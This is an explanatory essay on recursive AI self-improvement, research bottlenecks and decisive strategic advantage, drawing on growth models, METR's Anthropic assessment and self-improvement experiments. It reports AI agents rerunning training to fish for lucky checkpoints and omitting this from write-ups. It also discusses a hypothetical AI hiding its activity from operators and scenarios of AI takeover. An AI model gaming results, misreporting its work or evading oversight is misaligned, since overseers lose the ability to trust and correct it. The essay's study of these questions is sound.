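In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network software, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarizes his case: a brain is part of a system that includes a body, other people and culture, and people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do. In his view, most human intelligence is in civilization and its tools, which have been improving themselves for a long time. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that none of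 the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence alone. He expects AI to progress roughly linearly, as he thinks other sciences do.

The argument about lone designers is weak when applied to a population of AI systems. Thousands of researchers who share code and results have built AI models that none of them could have built alone, and a developer can run thousands of agents that also share code and results. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that if a system pursues its goals coherently, it matters little to everyone else whether it is one agent or a hundred.

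Chollet also pointed to children who grew up without human company and never acquired normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answered that human children have nearly always had other people around them, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. Such cases therefore don't show how much of a mind's ability has to come from outside. As a counterexample, he cited AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass the whole human tradition of Go, though Go has unusually clear rules.

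Chollet is right that civilization improves itself through its tools, and Hanson was right that this kind of self-improvement usually produces ordinary exponential growth. AI research might behave differently because its product can also be a researcher. A better microscope helps biologists but doesn't create more of them, and raising and educating new ones takes decades. A better AI model can do AI research itself, and a more efficient one lets the same chips run more copies.

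### A model of the loop

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* be the quality of their software, measured by how much work the chips can do with it. As *A* rises, research effort rises in proportion to *A*^*e*. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the effort needed for each further 1 per cent rises too, in proportion to *A*^*h*. Dividing effort by difficulty gives a growth rate of *c*·*A*^(*e*−*h*), where *c* sets the starting pace. If *k* stands for *e* − *h*, the speed of improvement is

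d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*^(1+*k*)

This *k* is different from the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium, and its threshold is zero instead of one. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−*k*) times as long as the one before, so when *k* is zero, *A* doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
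|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| *k* = 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| *k* = −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

With *k* at 0.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that even an endless series of them would take only about 7.7 years. Software can't improve forever, so before then the process would reach some limit that the model leaves out.

A negative *k* rules out this kind of explosion, but progress could still be fast. If the first doubling took two weeks because a huge number of AI researchers had just started work, ten doublings would take about 40 weeks even with *k* at −0.2, and would make the software about a thousand times as good.

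Whether *k* is positive depends largely on *h*, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as it did in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 20 times in between, so *h* was only about 0.2. If AI software behaved like chips, *k* would be positive as long as *e* was above 0.2. In other fields that Bloom's team examined, ideas became harder to find much faster relative to the progress made.

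The research organization Forethought has tried to estimate these quantities for AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better software without more chips. Davidson and Houlden estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, using a growth model like the one above. Their model adds an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, diminishing returns to having more researchers at once, and a limit to how good software can get.

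Davidson and Houlden measure the returns to research by *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, or equivalently if *k* is above zero. They estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If *e* is 1, *k* is then between −1.5 and 0.72, with a middle value of 0.17. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on thin data, and the range for *r* includes values at which progress would slow down.

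### Does research have to wait for computers?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If the stock of chips stays fixed, ten times as much thinking might produce much less than ten times as much progress.

How much less depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can to some extent, and labour and computing are equally important, a common economic model makes progress proportional to the square root of labour. If it can't, Amdahl's law applies. This is a rule from computer design about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a share *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

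1/((1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*)

times as fast. The table compares the two cases, with *f* at one half.

| Speed-up of research labour | Overall, if thinking can partly replace computing | Overall, if half the work has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2 times |

In the growth model, a square-root relationship would put *e* at 0.5, which could still exceed *h*. Under Amdahl's law, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so *e* falls towards zero and *k* becomes negative.

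A good researcher can use less computing by choosing experiments carefully, catching mistakes before a long run, and testing ideas on small models first. Better software also reduces the computing needed for each experiment. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and the only way to find out which is to run the large models.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal records. They estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half.

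The published estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the index's later growth rate at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

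METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

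In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She reasons that progress comes from both better software and more computing for training. If each normally supplies half of it and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

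Next, she assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important to software progress, as in the square-root model. Labour then has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Finally, she raises her estimate to about ten, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day, because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times, though people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

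In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, AI's share of the acceleration comes out below half. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, which is separate from the computing it uses to train its main models. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

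Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if research computing also doubles. The estimate of what AI contributed therefore depends heavily on how much research computing Anthropic added.

None of these figures measures *k*, which describes a loop with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers. A doubled pace also need not keep rising. If AI became no more useful while ideas got harder to find, progress would slow again. Cotra makes the same point, but she expects AI's help to keep growing because the models keep improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. That is evidence against a very high *h*, but it comes from only about a year of faster progress.

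### AI systems working without human researchers

Anthropic's researchers decide what their AI systems work on and judge the results. In October 2026, Owen and Bye tested what happens when AI systems have to do both themselves. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen that method or could use the internet.

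Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Fable described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This would be especially harmful in a research programme where results accumulate, because later agents would try to build on gains that did not exist.

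The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match its results. So they had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets a few AI attempts against a human success, and many human attempts to invent a training method also fail and go unpublished.

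Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

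The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. A reader pointed out that some failures, such as poor budgeting, might be due more to the harness than to the model. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a better harness or more targeted training could fix some of these weaknesses.

These failures can coexist with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because agents can do much of the programming and testing if people choose the questions and notice when a result looks wrong. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the same division of work in public attempts to make AI programs faster. In one contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. People made deeper contributions, including a new training algorithm called Muon that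 cut the time by 21 per cent. In another case, an AI method made part of the protein-prediction program AlphaFold more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

Human judgement may therefore be the part of AI research that AI does not yet speed up. If it makes up a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law implies that research can become at most ten times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. An AI system that acquired this judgement would remove that limit, so research could suddenly speed up even if AI had been improving steadily.

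### Systems that improve themselves

Several research teams have built small versions of the whole loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions, including some weaker ones, because any of them may lead to a later improvement. Its score on one set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But the weights of the language model it runs on never changed, so the agent was finding better ways to use the same model.

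Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. One of its discoveries shortened the training of Gemini by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up the training of the models it runs on, but the gain is far too small to make the next discovery noticeably easier. People also chose the problem and wrote the test. *How much has discovery accelerated?* warns that general instructions to an AI system can hide the human expertise that went into choosing problems, training the system and verifying its answers.

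*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more direct test of recursive improvement, using an open model with 27 billion weights for every role. The model writes a plan that divides a research task among copies of itself, carries out the plan, compares the result with its best one so far, and revises the plan. It then selects its best work, and the researchers train it on records of that work with the plans removed, so that it learns to work that way without them. The improved model then repeats the cycle.

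The researchers used two stronger commercial models as outside judges. On three new research tasks, the judges preferred the first-cycle model's work to the original model's 53.9 per cent of the time, and the second-cycle model's work to the original's 69.9 per cent of the time. They preferred the second-cycle model's work to the first's 60.8 per cent of the time, so the second cycle apparently helped more than the first.

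The improved model was also better at producing improvements, although it was trained only on research tasks. When the original model carried out the improved model's plans, the results beat those from its own plans 64 per cent of the time. The model's agreement with the outside judges about quality rose from 73 to 91 per cent in the first cycle, but only to 93 per cent in the second.

This is a real but small case of one gain making the next easier. Scores on four public research tests rose, in one case only from 0.473 to 0.482, and the model did no better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Two cycles are too few to establish a trend. Lee and colleagues found that a stronger outside model reached successful plans much sooner, and that replacing only the judge with a stronger model helped less than replacing both the judge and the planner. The main limit was therefore the model's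 ability to think of better plans.

Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026) concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no proof that this improvement reliably accelerates. Repeated optimization alone does not show acceleration, because a system can keep improving at a task without getting better at finding improvements. In November 2026, *What Improves, Who Drives It* still treated it as an open question whether such gains compound across generations.

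To settle whether AI research by AI systems would keep accelerating, an experiment would have to run for many generations with the same amount of computing in each, use tasks that the system did not choose, and have judges outside the research loop. The tenth doubling in performance would take about 29 per cent as much computing as the first if *k* were 0.2, and about three and a half times as much if *k* were −0.2.

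## How much would experiments in the physical world slow AI systems?

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers, though the tests use computing power. People developing a drug, a battery or an aircraft also have to wait for cells to grow, materials to wear out or prototypes to be built. If AI systems have to wait too, premise 3, that they can accumulate knowledge faster than people, may hold in some fields but not in others.

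### Learning from Go and learning from the world

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work, argues that the intelligence of any mind, whether a brain or a computer, is limited by the data available to it. On this view, people are capable mainly because they copy what earlier people found by trial and error. An AI system can copy all of that too, but it must then find anything new by trial and error, and most attempts fail.

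The essay contrasts this with Go. AlphaGo Zero could produce as many games as it needed by playing against itself, so in practice only the size of the model limited its skill. This worked because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, whereas a program that tests a million drugs on a simulated virus learns only about the virus its programmers described. Anthropic draws a similar contrast between software, which developers can test quickly, and biology, where few results are both meaningful and easy to verify.

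The essay applies the same reasoning to an AI system that tries to take over the world. No one has done this, so the system would have nobody to imitate and would have to learn by failing where people could see it. It might try to gather the data it needs secretly, but it would have no experience of doing that either.

Scaling laws are part of the evidence. These are formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of data its developers trained it on. A common form is

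error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. If *D* stays fixed, the error can't fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*, however large the model is. The essay treats *N* as a measure of thinking and *D* as a measure of observation, and regards a faster model as roughly equivalent to a larger one. Faster thinking about the same observations would then soon stop helping.

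But under the same formula, a small model also reaches a limit, however much data it has, and extra data bring diminishing returns too. If *b* is 0.3, halving the last term takes ten times as much data. The formula describes models that learn to predict text, so it can't show how much an agent would learn from an experiment it designed to answer a particular question.

One reader objected that intelligence is partly how fast someone learns. The essay's author agreed that a larger model gets more out of the same data, but thought that more data would quickly become more valuable. The author asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years. Most people would probably choose the papers, but those would contain fifty years of thinking as well as observations, so the choice doesn't show which of the two is more valuable.

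### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A system that had read everything would still lack part of human culture. In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023), the philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes recipes from skills. A recipe is a fixed procedure. For example, people remove the cyanide from manioc, a root crop, by scraping, grating and washing it, then leaving the starch to stand. They can do this without knowing why it works. A skill lets someone deal with new cases. No fixed procedure produces a stone handaxe, because stones vary too much in shape and in how they break. A skilled tracker can interpret combinations of footprints she has never seen.

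An AI model can learn a recipe from a book, but books contain only part of a skill. Asking experts isn't enough either, because they rarely understand everything they do and are sometimes wrong about it. Sterelny argues that people acquire skills through long practice, in surroundings that give them materials, help from others and a chance to experiment in relative safety. Laboratories and factories depend on similar know-how, such as recognizing at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy.

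An AI system could learn this know-how from films of skilled workers or by practising with a robot. It could also direct people who already have the skill. Engineers could make some skills unnecessary. For example, a machine that dispenses exact drops removes the need for a steady hand.

Practice in the physical world takes time, but perhaps only one robot would need to do it, since developers can copy what it has learned to others like it. The copies would still have to cope with differences in materials between workshops.

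### When half the work is experiment

Suppose a research project takes twelve months, half of it spent on experiments and half on reading, planning and analysis. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes six months, so it is only twice as fast, as Amdahl's law implies. It would take less time if better thinking also reduced the number of experiments.

| Experiments still needed | Length of project | Speed-up |
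|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 2 times |
| Half | 3 months | 4 times |
| A tenth | 18 days | 20 times |

Thinking can replace some experiments. For example, suppose one of 1,000 ingredients is contaminating a product. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the ingredients shows which half contains the culprit, and repeated halving finds it in ten tests.

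Most research problems don't divide this neatly, but the same principle applies. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends that AI agents choose which ideas to test based on how plausible each one is, what the test costs, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

Existing observations may also support conclusions that people have not yet drawn. *Limits to Learning* lists the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the measured speed of light, among the ideas and results behind Einstein's theories. The experiment took place in 1887, 18 years before Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

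Other experiments can't be avoided or sped up. A drug trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, however well the drug is designed.

The benefit of faster thinking also depends on how much of a field's work is physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) summarizes scenarios for different sciences from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). In biology, chemistry and materials science, researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. If AI did everything else, output in these fields would rise to three or four times today's level, compared with 15 or 16 times in fields such as computing. Amdahl's law alone would give 2.5 times for the laboratory sciences, so the higher figure depends on other assumptions in the model.

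With current AI in widespread use, the model gives gains of 1.41 times for chemistry and 1.96 times for computing. These are calculations, and nobody has measured such gains. The model also doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials.

### Where the bottleneck has moved

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

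If a laboratory produces ten ideas a month and can test eight, its backlog of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by twelve a month, but the laboratory still tests eight. It makes more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better ideas to test. A growing backlog therefore suggests that testing has become the tighter limit on discovery, even if testing is no slower than before.

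The survey can't show whether the untested ideas are any good. AI also makes weak hypotheses easy to generate, and a laboratory loses little by not testing them. The scientists also came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Among those who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Some checks also need a laboratory. Hall explains that checking a prediction about what a protein does means making the protein and testing it in a living system.

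### What simulation can replace

Simulators can be very useful for working out the consequences of what their builders know. The agents that widened the energy gap in a model of a fractional Chern insulator didn't need a physical material, because physicists could write down the equations. Someone would still have to make a material that behaves like the model.

Google's work on an automated biology bench shows both the uses and limits of simulation. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese news report by Zhang Mengran, describes an AI agent that designs molecules, has a robot test them, and uses the results to plan the next round. Before the robot moves, the software checks each step against a digital twin, a constantly updated virtual copy of the bench that tracks the arm's position and the liquid in each container. This can prevent a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well.

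The digital twin couldn't show whether the agent's molecules worked. In one search for molecules that recognize myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, the agent judged one molecule to be an improvement, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognize its target. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still reviewed its designs and supervised the robot.

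Other AI successes in science also rest on earlier experiments. The AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs have tended to come in fields that already had plenty of well-organized data, such as structural biology.

### An automated laboratory

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI systems could also run more of them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, was meant to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells.

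In each round, GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots then prepared the mixtures and measured how much of a glowing test protein each one produced. GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

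People loaded the chemicals and solved problems that the robots could not. In the first round, supposedly identical samples gave very different results because some ingredients were coming out of solution and the machines were dispensing others inaccurately. Staff changed the solutions and tested them by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17 per cent. They later improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that reported the previous best result. Performance jumped after these changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's own ideas.

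The shape of the container made a surprising difference to the yield. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a two-millilitre tube, but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the robots used for most tests. Smith and colleagues think oxygen was probably the reason. *Limits to Learning* predicts that details like this will defeat plans based on reasoning alone, but the laboratory found this one by testing the same mixtures in several containers.

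The timing suggests that automated laboratories could become much faster. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so six successive rounds would need only five days if all the plates in a round could run at once. More robots or fewer repairs could shorten the rest of the six months. The price of chemicals may then become the limit. OpenAI notes that it starts to matter most when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions in the time people would take to run dozens.

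This experiment also suited robots unusually well, because every mixture used similar steps and could be scored by the protein's glow. Automated laboratories now work around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments they can handle are still fairly limited, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

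### Many systems observing at once

AI systems can make observations outside a laboratory. A system that repairs machines or manages crops learns something from each job, and thousands of copies that pool what they learn can collect more experience in a week than one person can in a lifetime. Sterelny's account of foragers suggests why this could matter. An observant person could discover almost any single fact that foragers know about plants, but nobody could discover all of these facts alone, since foragers may recognize hundreds or thousands of species. A large population of AI systems could divide such a search among its members.

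Having many observers helps with collecting separate facts and with seeing events so rare that one observer would hardly ever see them. It helps less when each step depends on the result of the last. A thousand laboratories can try a thousand versions of an experiment at once, but they can't begin the next round until the first results arrive.

Widespread use also weakens the claim that an AI system can learn only by failing conspicuously. Companies expect new products to make mistakes and often pay to have them fixed. A widely used system can therefore learn from many failures at the work people give it without alarming anyone, though it would get much less practice at seizing power.

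According to *Limits to Learning*, a single AI system could not threaten humanity, but a group could. If people let many AI agents run part of the economy by themselves, the agents could develop their own culture, and copying would make it easy to add more of them. The essay predicts that this would happen slowly, with people relying on the agents more and more until they could no longer manage without them.

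## When would a lead in tools and knowledge become decisive?

A decisive advantage lets its holder prevail even when everyone else resists. AI agents would have some power over people who could no longer manage without them, but that alone would not be decisive. Superior knowledge is not enough by itself either. Someone who knows how to build a better weapon still needs a factory to make it and people or machines to use it, all working to the same plan, and has to finish before rivals learn to build one too.

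For AI systems, the most direct resource is chips. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most kinds of work, the computing available to run it will largely determine economic power, much as labour does now. Better knowledge can make up for a shortage of chips, but only up to a point. Software that gets 64 times as much work out of each chip only offsets a rival's 64-fold advantage in chips.

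Obstacles outside the laboratory can also limit what knowledge can achieve. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went to bureaucracy. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore change little. He concluded that AI might have a modest effect on the world until it could get around such obstacles, and then a sudden one. For example, a system that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would behave itself because they would probably catch it if it didn't, while a slightly better system that could hide everything would misbehave. This assumes that the system judges its own abilities correctly, since one that acted too early would give people a warning.

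### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose that capability, such as the amount of engineering a developer's AI can do on a given stock of chips, doubles every *T* months, and that a rival is *L* months behind. The leader then has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the rival's capability.

| Capability doubles every | Rival one month behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.41 times |
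| 3 months | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

The same six-month delay can therefore be a minor setback in one period, when it leaves the rival with 71 per cent of the leader's capability, and disastrous in another, when it leaves the rival with 1/64 of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used this idea in 2019 to argue that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country thirty years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world, since its warships or aircraft would have outclassed everyone else's. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and he gave at least a 30 per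 cent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

No country gained a decisive lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took plans and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo argued that thieves then had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, while an AI company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

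He later wrote, "My original argument was wrong," in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a rival gains 100 ideas a year, a leader with 300 extra ideas is three years ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and the leader needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

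Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks.

The table applies this to a rival that starts six months behind, while the doubling time falls from a year to a month.

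| What speeds the projects up | Rival's delay | Leader's capability relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own secret discoveries | Stays at six months | Rises from 1.41 to 64 times |
| Only discoveries that both can use | Falls to about two weeks | Stays at 1.41 times |

The figure of 64 therefore depends on secrecy as well as speed. Kokotajlo now thinks keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He still thinks a decisive advantage is more likely than in earlier periods, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does.

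Christiano had objected to the original argument for a different reason. An AI project needs chips, energy and other people's inventions, which it gets by trading. One that sold nothing in a booming economy would soon be poor compared with its competitors. But a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, and a government could tax the boom to pay for a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

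Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism, using better technology than its opponents have, rather than fighting the country. In most versions of this scenario, AI systems that the company built or bought already control it.

### Do leads last?

Kokotajlo's correction brings him closer to Hanson's view that innovations spread. If they do, the whole economy grows and no single project can keep much of the growth for itself. A firm that makes 1 per cent of the world's discoveries and keeps them all secret has hardly any advantage, because it can use 100 discoveries for every 99 available to everyone else.

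Kokotajlo suggests that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough to gain a decisive advantage. If it kept all its discoveries secret and the others published all of theirs, it could use 100 discoveries for every 70 that they could. Having 43 per cent more doesn't look decisive unless the extra discoveries help it make further ones much faster, or happen to include something like a new weapon.

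The leading developers seem very close together in late 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that in November they released proofs on the same day that settled another old problem, on the limits of algebraic calculation. If one of them had been a year ahead in mathematics, it would probably have published these results long before the other.

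Models with openly published weights are further behind, but not by much. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's new open model passed 65 per cent of the tasks on the company's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer can't take it back from rivals.

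These comparisons may understate the real gaps, because developers have stronger models they have not released. Hanson's argument is about whole economies, and it applies better to what competitors can see and buy than to what a laboratory keeps private.

### Modern humans and Neanderthals

Modern humans arrived in Europe about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans, according to *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (Stanford News, 2016). If the Neanderthals lost to competitors with better tools, a lead in culture alone was decisive.

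Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether this could happen even if modern humans started out with the smaller population. They adapted a standard ecological model of two species competing for the same resources:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *b*₁₂*N*₂)/*M*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *b*₂₁*N*₁)/*M*₂)

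Here 1 stands for Neanderthals and 2 for modern humans. *N* is a group's population, *r* is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and *M* is the largest population it can sustain. The number *b*₁₂ measures how much one modern human takes from the Neanderthals' resources, compared with one more Neanderthal.

In the ordinary model, *M* is fixed. Gilpin and his colleagues let it rise with a group's level of culture, which in turn rises with population because larger groups come up with more innovations. An isolated group can then settle into one of two stable states, either a large population with an advanced culture or a small population with a simple one. Which state it reaches may depend on historical accident.

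Neanderthals die out if *b*₁₂*M*₂ is greater than *M*₁, where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans that could live in the area without the other group, and *b*₁₂ is the competitive effect of one modern human on Neanderthals, relative to that of one more Neanderthal. Suppose *b* is 0.8 in both directions. If each group could reach 1,000 people on its own, they coexist at about 556 each. If better tools allow the modern human population to reach 2,000, it competes with Neanderthals as strongly as 1,600 more Neanderthals would. The area can support only 1,000, so the Neanderthals disappear. This happens even if only 50 modern humans arrive among 1,000 Neanderthals, as long as the newcomers keep their tools.

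But 50 people might not keep their tools, since in this model a small population tends to lose culture. Gilpin and colleagues found that the smaller group was more likely to win if populations grew faster than culture changed, because it could then multiply before its culture declined. It was also more likely to win if the cultural difference made competition itself more unequal, for example if better-equipped hunters took more of the prey.

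*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version of the model, which follows Neanderthals and modern humans as they spread across a landscape. The first modern humans to arrive are thinly scattered, and few of them are skilled. The cultural difference between the two groups may set off a second wave later, so in this model the early stages of a replacement may not look like one.

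Wakano and colleagues leave out interbreeding and the possibility that Neanderthals copied modern humans' techniques. The second omission matters more for the comparison with AI, because they assume that one group's lead in culture doesn't spread to the other, an assumption Hanson disputes.

Archaeologists also disagree about whether there was a lead. Some see no substantial differences in technology or thinking between Neanderthals and modern humans, and attribute the Neanderthals' disappearance to modern humans' greater numbers. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that the Neanderthals' small numbers alone might have wiped them out, even without competition. In small, scattered groups, people have trouble finding mates. In one of their simulations, a population of 1,000 always died out within 10,000 years if this difficulty lengthened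 the average gap between a woman's births from three years to four. Gaps of four years are common among recent hunter-gatherers.

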